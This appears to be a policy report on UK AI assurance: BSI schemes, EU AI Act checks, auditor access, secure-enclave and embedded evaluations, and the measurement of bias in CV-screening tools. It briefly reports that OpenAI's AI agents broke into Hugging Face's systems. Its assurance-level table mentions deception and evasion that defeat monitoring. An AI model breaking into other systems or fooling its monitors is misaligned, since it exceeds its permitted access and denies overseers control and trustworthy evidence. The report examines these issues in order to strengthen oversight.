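On 14 October 2026, BSI launched three assessments of AI products. The table is based on Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

| Scheme | What BSI assesses | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric AI | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data, against the EU's AI Act | For now, help in preparing for the legal assessment; later, the legal certificate and an attestation about quality management |
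| Performance of LLM applications | Finished applications such as chatbots, for correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | An independent evaluation that lists strengths and areas for improvement |
| Risk management for AI products | How well a company identifies and controls one product's risks, using a framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and the standard ISO/IEC 23894 | A certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust |

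The LLM scheme might apply to the CV tool if the tool uses a language model to summarise CVs, but the biometric scheme would not. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data and instructions to the model, so the results should resemble what the employer will see in use. But Biometric Update's list of possible measures doesn't include differences between groups of people, so the employer would have to ask whether BSI had tested for them.

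The risk management scheme is closer to what the employer needs. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* offers this scheme for individual products, so it is more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The employer could learn whether the supplier had identified bias as a risk of this tool and had suitable controls. The certificate would still cover how the supplier handled the risk, so the employer would need the technical report to find out whether BSI had measured the tool's bias.

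An older BSI service may fit best. BSI's *AI Performance* (2025), a leaflet for venture capital investors, describes a service in which assessors verify a manufacturer's claims about a system's performance, bias and robustness. The service ends in a confirmation letter, and it appears to be the auditing service that the government described in the roadmap. The letter is only as useful as the claims it confirms, so an employer has to read both. For example, BSI could correctly confirm a supplier's claim that its tool passes women at no less than half the rate of men.

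BSI's marketing is also easy to misread. *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* correctly mentions that accreditation bodies in three countries have accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, but this covers the certification of management systems and doesn't mean that anyone has accredited the LLM test. *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises "accredited CE certification", which allows a product onto the EU market, but BSI can't yet issue the legal certificate.

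### Whether waiting still makes sense

The government's case for postponement is now much weaker for accreditation than for process certification. UKAS was able to accredit certifiers before the whole assurance market matured because they had an international standard to certify against. It could presumably do the same for bias testing once there is an agreed method. The roadmap's reasons support introducing accreditation one standard at a time better than they support postponing it generally.

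The lack of agreed methods is still a serious obstacle to process certification. But waiting also has a downside, since companies are already selling their own assessments. SGS offers technical testing, TÜV Rheinland offers AI testing and TÜV SÜD sells voluntary assessments. Biometric Update warns that such services are not interchangeable. If BSI and SGS each test the CV tool in their own way, the employer can't easily compare the results. One participant in the Common Criteria survey complained of "certification overload", and AI buyers could soon have the same complaint.

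A reasonable compromise would be to start by certifying one narrow method, such as comparing how a hiring tool treats men and women. The government could set an expiry date on each certificate so that auditors have to update the method. The certificate would cover only part of an audit, and experts would have to agree on how to choose the test CVs. But this would show whether certification is as slow and costly for AI assurance as the government fears.

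### Compulsory checks under the EU AI Act

The EU has gone further than the UK by making some checks a legal condition of selling AI. Suppliers of systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk must first show that the systems meet requirements on matters such as risk management and data. Some suppliers may carry out this "conformity assessment" themselves, while others need a notified body, an outside organisation that EU authorities have designated.

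European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who needs one:

- **Biometric systems**, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, need a notified body unless the supplier has fully applied European standards or specifications approved for the Act. A supplier that has applied them may choose to assess itself. Systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are don't count as high-risk biometrics.
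- **Systems in seven other sensitive areas**, including employment and education, do not need a notified body. Their suppliers assess themselves.
- **AI in products that already have EU safety rules**, such as medical devices, follows the procedure for that product, which may or may not involve an outside body.

The CV tool belongs to the employment group, so even under the EU's law its supplier can check its own work. The Commission can require outside assessment in these areas later, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

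A notified body's assessment is more thorough than ISO/IEC 42001 certification because it covers the AI system as well as its management. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body examines the supplier's quality management and technical documents, and runs its own tests if the supplier's tests are inadequate. If the training data fail to meet the requirements, the supplier must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the body carries out periodic audits.

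The EU also addresses the problem of static certificates. The supplier tells the notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Systems that continue to learn after sale don't need a new assessment for changes the supplier specified in advance. UK certification of bias tests could use a similar procedure, with small changes to a method needing only a supplement.

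The EU has had trouble getting the system ready. The rules for biometrics, employment and the other sensitive areas were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The main reasons it gives are late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities the Act requires. This supports the UK government's view that standards have to come first, since a legal deadline didn't produce them on time.

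Better standards could have opposite effects on the market for third-party checks in the UK and the EU. British ministers expect standards to help assurance firms by making their work more credible. In the EU, a supplier of biometric systems that fully applies the approved standards no longer has to hire a notified body, though some will do so anyway to reassure customers.

### British firms that sell into the EU

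A British company that sells CV-screening software to employers in the EU will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. It can assess itself, though it may want to pay for outside help with preparation. If it has lawfully sold at least one copy in the EU before the deadline, it may keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption may not last long for software that suppliers update often.

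The company also has to choose between management standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the general governance of AI, while the newer BS EN 18286 covers the quality management that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. According to BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a company that follows BS EN 18286 can be presumed to comply with the Act. Under EU law, this presumption applies only to standards listed in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements they cover. Good quality management would not by itself prove that the CV tool was accurate.

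British assurance firms would find it harder to carry out the compulsory checks, because only bodies designated under the AI Act may do so, and UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had given it temporary accreditation to assess biometric systems. The council accredited a rival, DEKRA, the same month. By mid-October neither firm had announced its designation as a notified body. A small British firm without BSI's international business would probably struggle to get accredited this way. Outside regulated products, the compulsory market is for now limited to biometrics.

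Voluntary certificates are more easily accepted abroad, but BSI holds American, Dutch and British accreditation for the same ISO/IEC 42001 service. This suggests that some customers want an accreditor they know. UKAS has brought together an international group, the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, to work on the problem. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, is also one of the independent experts on the UK's consortium. He says the group supports mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's AI certifications. The Common Criteria already has a formal agreement of this kind, but 46% of those who answered the question in Sun and colleagues' survey said recognition was lacking among the countries where they sold their products.

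## What assurers need to see inside an AI system

An auditor can learn a lot about a CV-screening tool by feeding it CVs and reading the scores. But the auditor needs information from the supplier to find out why the scores differ between groups, or whether the supplier would notice if the gap grew. The roadmap gives assurance firms no right to that information, so they depend on what each supplier agrees to share.

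### Five kinds of information

In the roadmap, the UK government lists five kinds of information that an assurer may need. The table applies them to the CV tool.

| Kind of information | Example for the CV tool | What an assessor could check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that set the limits of the system's functions and use | A statement that the tool is for office jobs and should not reject anyone without human review | Whether the employer stays within those limits |
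| Inputs and outputs | The CVs in the training data; the scores the tool gives | Whether the data include enough disabled applicants; whether scores differ between groups |
| The algorithm and its parameters | The training method and the numbers the model learned | Which features of a CV raise or lower its score |
| Oversight and change management | Monitoring records and a log of updates and repairs | Whether anyone noticed when an update made the tool less fair |
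| Governance documents | Policies, risk assessments and the names of those responsible | Whether somebody has the authority to withdraw the tool |

The supplier doesn't hold all of this. The employer knows whom it interviewed and how often its recruiters overrode the scores. If the supplier built the tool on another company's language model, it may never have seen that model's parameters or training data. The auditor could then need help from three companies, only one of which is a client.

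Brundage and colleagues would add incident reports, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with staff. Interviews are useful because policies describe only what is supposed to happen. A recruiter might tell the auditor that nobody has time for the human reviews the policy requires.

### From documents to full access

The government describes a range of access, from relevant documents to "white box" access to the system's inner workings. With black-box access, an assessor can submit inputs and see outputs but nothing in between. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, along with material such as samples of test logs.

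| Access | A claim it could support | A claim it could not support |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | The supplier has a written procedure for measuring bias | The supplier follows the procedure |
| Black-box | The tool passed men and women at similar rates on 2,000 test CVs | The tool is equally fair on CVs unlike those in the test |
| Grey-box | The auditor repeated the supplier's own bias test and got the same result | No faults exist in the parts that the auditor didn't sample |
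| White-box | The tool ignores applicants' postcodes | The employer uses the scores properly |

Black-box tests are weakest at finding rare faults. Suppose an unusual phrase causes the tool to reject one good CV in 1,000. The chance that a random sample of *n* CVs includes no such CV is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 CVs and 5% for 3,000. An auditor who could study the training data might guess which phrases to test, and so find the fault with a handful of CVs.

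Even with white-box access, an auditor may not understand how a tool works. The auditor can see how much each feature counts in a simple scoring formula, but a large language model's parameters are billions of numbers, so the auditor will still learn much of what matters by testing it. The auditor also has to confirm that the version examined is the one employers use.

More access is therefore not always worth the trouble. An employer can get a fairly good answer about whether the tool favours men from a black-box test. To find out whether it will still be fair next year, the employer needs the supplier's monitoring records, which even complete access to the model would not provide.

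### Why companies refuse

Commercial secrecy is the obvious reason for developers to restrict assurers' access. According to *Position: Ensuring mutual privacy* (2025), the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so companies that don't publish their parameters have a strong incentive to prevent leaks. Developers and governments also increasingly treat the parameters as a matter of national security. A CV-screening tool costs far less to build, but its training data and scoring method may be most of what a small supplier owns.

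Training data also raise a privacy problem, because the CVs contain the names and work histories of people who never expected an auditor to read them. Brundage and colleagues also worry that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information, and that an auditor who works for several rivals could carry secrets from one to another.

The government also lists less calculated reasons. A company may prioritise releasing its product, or may not realise that its system poses risks. Some companies have no established practice for recording information about their systems. A supplier that didn't keep its old training data can't show an auditor what changed, even if it is willing to.

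Auditors also need to keep their test CVs secret from the supplier. If the supplier sees them, it can adjust the tool to do well on them, and the next audit will show an improvement that real applicants don't experience.

### Guidelines and transparency standards

The government named three possible remedies: guidelines, transparency standards and secure technical environments. The guidelines would build on the map of information needs that the consortium is drawing up. From them, a supplier could learn in advance that a bias audit requires scores and applicants' characteristics but not source code, which would save some negotiation and reduce the risk of sharing too much. The guidelines would do little to persuade a supplier that knows its tool is biased to share this information.

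Transparency standards could help most with poor records, because a developer that follows one knows from the start what to record. The government's example is IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international association of engineers. According to the roadmap, IEEE 7001 requires all government-funded AI systems to meet appropriate transparency standards. This is doubtful, because a technical standard binds only those who adopt it unless a law, a contract or a funder makes it compulsory.

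### The secure-enclave pilot

As an example of a secure environment, the government cited a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. The pilot used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer's hardware where software can process data that nobody outside can read, including the computer's owner. The aim was to let AISI test a model without seeing its parameters or revealing the test to Anthropic.

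Neither side risked real secrets in the 2024 pilot. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, explain that GPT-2, an old and freely available language model, stood in for Anthropic's model. Five rows of a biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential questions. The process had four steps:

1. AISI and Anthropic each put their material on a server of their own, together with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
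2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the code for the test.
3. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, including the rules on who would receive the results. The enclave's hardware signed a record of the software it was running, and checking services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA confirmed that the record was genuine.
4. The model and questions travelled to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher, erased what was left and shut down.

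Participants took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on the test and run it, with everyone on the same call. Waiting for the computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and the human steps took the other 96% or so. A real test with longer code and cautious lawyers would presumably take much longer to approve. Participants also found the security checks too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

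The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in this way, but it did not show that the method would protect a valuable model. The researcher could see the model's whole design, or architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warn that larger groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their communications.

A test in August 2026 was more convincing because it involved real secrets on both sides, which the earlier pilot had lacked. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outsiders tested one of Google's smaller Gemini models with confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, the auditing organisation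 where Miles Brundage works. They could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see their questions or the model's answers. Both accounts come from participants in the test.

Even so, the evaluators essentially had black-box access. The enclave made their results more credible by keeping the questions secret, but it gave them no information about how Google trained the model or what Google's staff knew about the model's faults.

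The method could suit a bias audit, which needs personal data that neither side should share freely. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a precedent, a 2023 project with the French video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers studied the effects of the platform's algorithms using data on which videos people had been shown, without seeing the data. An auditor could similarly test the CV tool on real applications without giving them to the supplier. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

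### Four levels of assurance

Better access is only worth the cost if it justifies more confidence in the result. Brundage and colleagues try to link access to confidence explicitly with four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Time and cost | Confidence it justifies | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
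| 1: limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | The system has no glaring problems | Differences between policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across the company | Months; $1 million or more | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud |
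| 3: high | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | The conclusion is very likely to be true | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The conclusion would hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

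The levels differ mainly in how much auditors take on trust. At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, for instance by repeating some of the company's tests. At level 3, they still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works, and at level 4, they check the equipment too.

A high level is not a good mark for the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

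Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. The levels draw on practice in finance, aviation and arms control, not on trials of how many faults auditors find with each kind of access. More access plausibly justifies more confidence, but this has not been measured.

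An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows why the levels include time as well as access. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers then had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three said the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong.

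Even a level 1 audit would probably cost too much for a small supplier of CV software, but stating what the auditor took on trust would cost almost nothing. The auditor could write in the report that they ran 2,000 CVs through the tool but did not verify the supplier's description of its training data. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. That would give suppliers some incentive to cooperate even without a legal duty.

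### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. There was no template contract for this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

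Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. It is developing three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

- **First tier:** evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, has this access.
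- **Second tier:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and evaluators can challenge them in public.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is in this tier.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and Apollo's are the best documented. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

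| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and, in general, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
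| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on risk | OpenAI approves the staff in advance, though Apollo can ask for others |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but can use what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact narrow categories set in advance; METR can object publicly | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

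Some of these details come from Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries its architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic may still share it, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September, its principles for outside assessment already included time to fix problems before the findings came out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own safety policy, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

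Critics said that OpenAI had not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow scopes and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem discreetly. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

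Still, the assessors will see much that outsiders normally can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, unfinished versions of models and discussions with the engineers responsible. Mowshowitz considers the four organisations good choices and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily. Apollo can also tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

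Both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms. According to CNA, the companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. But the same information may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. METR's right to object publicly to a redaction is a sensible response, because readers at least learn that something is missing. A contract to audit a CV tool could include the same clause.

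### The interruption to AISI's access

AISI tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. But on 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it beforehand, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had been given access.

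Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Both companies released models on 22 September. AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ministers never confirmed a wider interruption, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes.

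On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement came 20 days after the September releases and nearly six weeks after Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the restored access to Narayan's lobbying. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the speech in which Narayan described talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland.

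The interruption was short, but it shows how little a voluntary agreement guarantees. AISI had not broken its terms or published anything embarrassing. It is also the best-funded government agency focused on regularly testing such models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. AISI regained access through diplomacy at the highest level, help that a small assurance firm shut out by a software supplier would not have. When asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

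### A legal right to look

One argument for a legal right of access is that companies with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse it. A right would also protect assessors who publish unwelcome findings from losing access to the next model. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, and one important difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

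A right of access could be graduated, as it is in the EU's AI Act. Notified bodies are entitled to full access to the data used for training and testing. They can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only with a reasoned request and after exhausting other reasonable ways to check compliance.

Security is the most serious objection to giving auditors this access. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model, and the developer can't take it back. If the law gave many auditors access to the most advanced models, thieves and foreign intelligence services would have more people to target. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk and propose to limit it by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, and by dividing sensitive material among them. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and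 the security testers they hire to attack their systems. These precautions make theft harder, but an auditor could still remember a valuable idea.

The objection is much weaker for CV software. A law could entitle auditors to run test CVs and read the supplier's bias records without receiving the parameters. Auditors could then answer most of an employer's questions, and a leak would hurt the supplier but not national security.

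A British law would also work better for CV tools than for frontier models. Parliament could make access a condition of selling hiring software in the UK, and most suppliers would probably accept it to keep their customers. But an American developer under pressure from the White House could respond to a similar condition by releasing its model in Britain later, or not at all.

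## Funding and measurement science for new assurance tools

The UK government promised £11 million for new ways to check AI systems, with a first round of applications in spring 2026, but no round appears to have opened by early December 2026. The government committed £10.5 million to a Centre for AI Measurement, which may have used up nearly all of the fund. A small firm with an idea for a better bias test of CV-screening tools therefore has nowhere obvious to apply, though it could still benefit if the Centre works out how to measure bias properly.

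### The case for public money

In the roadmap, the UK government gave three reasons for paying for new assurance methods. Private companies have weak incentives to invest in them, assurance firms see little of how developers build AI, and AI is advancing so quickly that tests must be updated constantly. The government thought AI was increasingly likely to match or beat people at most cognitive tasks "in the near future".

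The roadmap doesn't explain why private incentives are weak, but one likely reason is that a good test is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. Suppose a firm spends £300,000 on a better bias test. If it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for nothing. If it keeps the method secret, it can charge for the test, but nobody else can check the results or compare them with another auditor's. This is a good argument for public funding of shared methods and test data, but a weaker one for subsidising a product that one firm will own and sell.

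Limited access to AI systems is a problem that funding alone won't solve, because a grant doesn't oblige a developer to show anyone its system. The funder could help by requiring each applicant to bring a developer as a partner, which would also serve the roadmap's aim of getting developers and assurance providers to do research together.

AI tools can change quickly. The CV tool scores the CVs it receives this year, but next year the supplier might also let it search for candidates online and write to them. An auditor who only compares the scores of men and women would then miss any bias in whom the tool contacts. Somebody has to design a test for this bias before many customers know they need it.

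Private incentives may be getting stronger. techUK reports that investors want assurance evidence before buying into a company, insurers consider it, and buyers increasingly write AI governance into contracts. This gives firms a reason to invest in tests, but mainly ones that convince customers, most of whom can't tell whether a test is accurate.

### Where the £11 million went

In January 2026, DSIT hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to run the new Centre. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists the contract's value as £10.5 million without VAT and £12.6 million with it. The contract runs for four years from April 2026, so the Centre gets about £2.6 million a year before VAT.

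It is unclear whether the Centre is part of the fund. NPL called the Centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, Horton's *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) called it a "central pillar", and ITPro reported that it forms part of the £11 million. But the UK government's progress report that same month listed the fund and the Centre separately, and repeated that the fund's first round would open in spring. Narayan, the AI minister, also listed them separately in a March answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The amount left for other applicants depends on which account is right.

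| How the Centre relates to the fund | Left for open competition |
|---|---|
| Part of the fund, and the £11 million excludes VAT | £500,000 |
| Part of the fund, and the £11 million includes VAT | Nothing; the contract exceeds the fund by £1.6 million |
| Separate from the fund | £11 million |

The Centre is probably part of the fund. The two sums are very similar, NPL says the Centre will deliver the fund's objectives, and the spring round didn't happen. When a peer asked what ministers were doing to support innovation in AI assurance, the minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026) mentioned the Centre but not the fund. But no minister seems to have said that the government has shrunk or cancelled the competition.

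Later sources are no clearer. In June, the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026) reported that it had "established" the fund, but named no round or winner. In July, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), listed the fund as active and still described the full £11 million as money for research, pilots and prototypes. In September, techUK invited its members to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", so the trade association closest to the policy apparently still expected a round. NPL may distribute some of the money itself. Its invitation to the Centre's official launch on 10 November, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, promised details of "future funding and support opportunities".

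DSIT awarded the contract without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. This is plausible, since the country has only one national measurement institute. The performance targets are harder to defend, because the Centre could meet them without any auditor adopting a new test. The targets in the DSIT notice are at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total.

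### Other public money for assurance

Firms that develop assurance tools can look elsewhere, though most of the alternatives favour security and the most advanced AI:

- **Benchmark data.** Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, a competition run by the government's innovation agency, was for projects costing £500,000 to £750,000 that started by September 2026. This is the closest thing to the missing round, but Innovate UK did not present it as part of the fund.
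- **Venture capital.** The government's Sovereign AI Fund invests in British AI companies. "AI for trust, integrity and assurance" is one of its five priorities, according to a Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund*.
- **Government contracts.** A £100 million scheme pays companies to solve problems for public bodies. One of its first four challenges was to help organisations manage the risks of AI agents, as described in ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services*.

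The contracts scheme had grown to £180 million by 2 December, when the government named the first two winners. Neither winning project is mainly about assurance. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, one will help the armed forces run AI and the other will make computing cheaper.

In the autumn 2026 Budget, the government gave AISI another £120 million, more than ten times the assurance fund. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists money for biosecurity, cyber security and chip design among its highlights, but nothing for the assurance fund. A firm that tests hiring software for bias could try the Sovereign AI Fund, but investors want a company that will grow, and a bias test that everybody can use for free might never make a profit.

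### What measurement science adds

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure things reliably. NPL says the Centre will work on defining what an AI test measures, on quantifying uncertainty and on making results repeatable and comparable. For the CV tool, this comes down to three requirements:

1. **A defined quantity.** "Bias" is too vague to measure. "The difference between the percentages of men and women that version 4.2 passes, on CVs for British office jobs" is specific enough.
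2. **A stated uncertainty.** The auditor gives a range around the result, because a different sample of CVs would have produced a slightly different number.
3. **A result that others can repeat.** A second laboratory that follows the same written method should get the same answer, within the stated uncertainty.

Metrologists also want measurements to be traceable, meaning that a chain of comparisons connects each one to an agreed reference. A shop can trust its scales because someone has checked them against a known weight, which someone else has checked against a more accurate one. AI auditors have no equivalent of the known weight. The Centre could build one, such as a CV tool with a bias of known size, for auditors to test their methods on.

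NPL's *Getting the measure of AI* also recommends measuring the whole system and its real-world effects, as well as the model. The employer's recruiters might ignore the CV tool's scores, or look only at the top ten. A small gap in scores could then produce no gap in interviews, or a large one.

### Two bias tests that disagree

Suppose two auditors test the same version of the CV tool. Both measure the gap between men's and women's pass rates, but one uses ten times as many CVs. The numbers here are invented.

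| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| CVs tested | 200 men, 200 women | 2,000 men, 2,000 women |
| Men passed | 60 (30%) | 600 (30%) |
| Women passed | 48 (24%) | 540 (27%) |
| Gap | 6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| 95% range for the gap | −2.7 to 14.7 points | 0.2 to 5.8 points |

An employer who sees only the gaps would think that A found twice as much bias as B. The ranges show that the results don't conflict. They come from the standard formula

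gap ± 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂ )

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of CVs. If an auditor repeated the test many times with fresh CVs, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true gap. A's range is so wide that the tool might favour men heavily or favour women slightly. B's test is good evidence of some bias against women, though the gap could be very small.

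An auditor needs four times as many CVs to halve the width of the range. At B's pass rates, a range of one point either side of the result would take about 15,600 CVs from each group.

The formula accounts only for random variation between samples. If auditor A collected CVs from graduates and auditor B from warehouse workers, the tool might treat women differently in the two groups, in which case collecting more CVs would not make the results agree. The auditors would be measuring different quantities, so the written method has to state where the CVs come from.

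Auditors can also disagree when they have the same data. Suppose the tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a panel of recruiters separately decides who is qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified, according to the panel | 400 | 300 |
| Passed by the tool | 300 | 225 |
| Passed and qualified | 280 | 210 |
| Share of all applicants passed | 30% | 22.5% |
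| Share of qualified applicants passed | 70% | 70% |

An auditor who compares all applicants reports a gap of 7.5 points, while one who compares only the qualified applicants reports no gap. Both calculations are correct, and a second laboratory could reproduce either result.

The second metric seems fairer to the supplier, because it doesn't count a difference in qualifications against the tool. But it relies on the panel's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose the recruiters on the panel shared the tool's bias and overlooked 50 qualified women, all of whom the tool rejected. Then 350 women were actually qualified, the tool passed 60% of them, and the true gap among qualified applicants was ten points, which the metric didn't detect.

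Measurement science can force the auditors to state which quantity they measured and how they decided who was qualified. But which gap matters more depends on equality law and on what people think is fair, so more precise tests would not end every argument between auditors. They would at least show employers whether two auditors disagree about the facts or about what to measure.

### The claim about harmful metrics

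The roadmap's best-known evidence of bad measurement is the figure of "as much as 38%" for the share of AI governance tools with potentially harmful metrics. The figure comes from the World Privacy Forum's report *Risky Analysis*. The roadmap explains the figure poorly, and it fails all three of the requirements above.

First, DSIT's roadmap applied the figure to tools that may use a harmful metric, whereas its earlier account of the Forum's count also covered tools that only mention or recommend one. A guide explaining how the 70% comparison in the example above can mislead could still fit the earlier wording, because it mentions the comparison.

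Second, the roadmap doesn't give the number of tools assessed. Eight tools out of 21 and 190 out of 500 are both 38%, but the second would be far stronger evidence. "As much as" doesn't express uncertainty properly either, since it suggests a maximum without showing how anyone calculated it.

Third, the government didn't name the metrics or say what made them harmful, so readers can't repeat the count from the roadmap alone. Those details matter because a metric can be sound in one use and misleading in another. For example, comparing the pass rates of qualified applicants is reasonable if the employer has a good independent way to judge qualifications, but risky if the only judges are the recruiters whose decisions the tool learned from.

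The figure still supports the case for a measurement centre, because it suggests that some published tools recommend poor methods.

### Grants in Britain and pairings in Singapore

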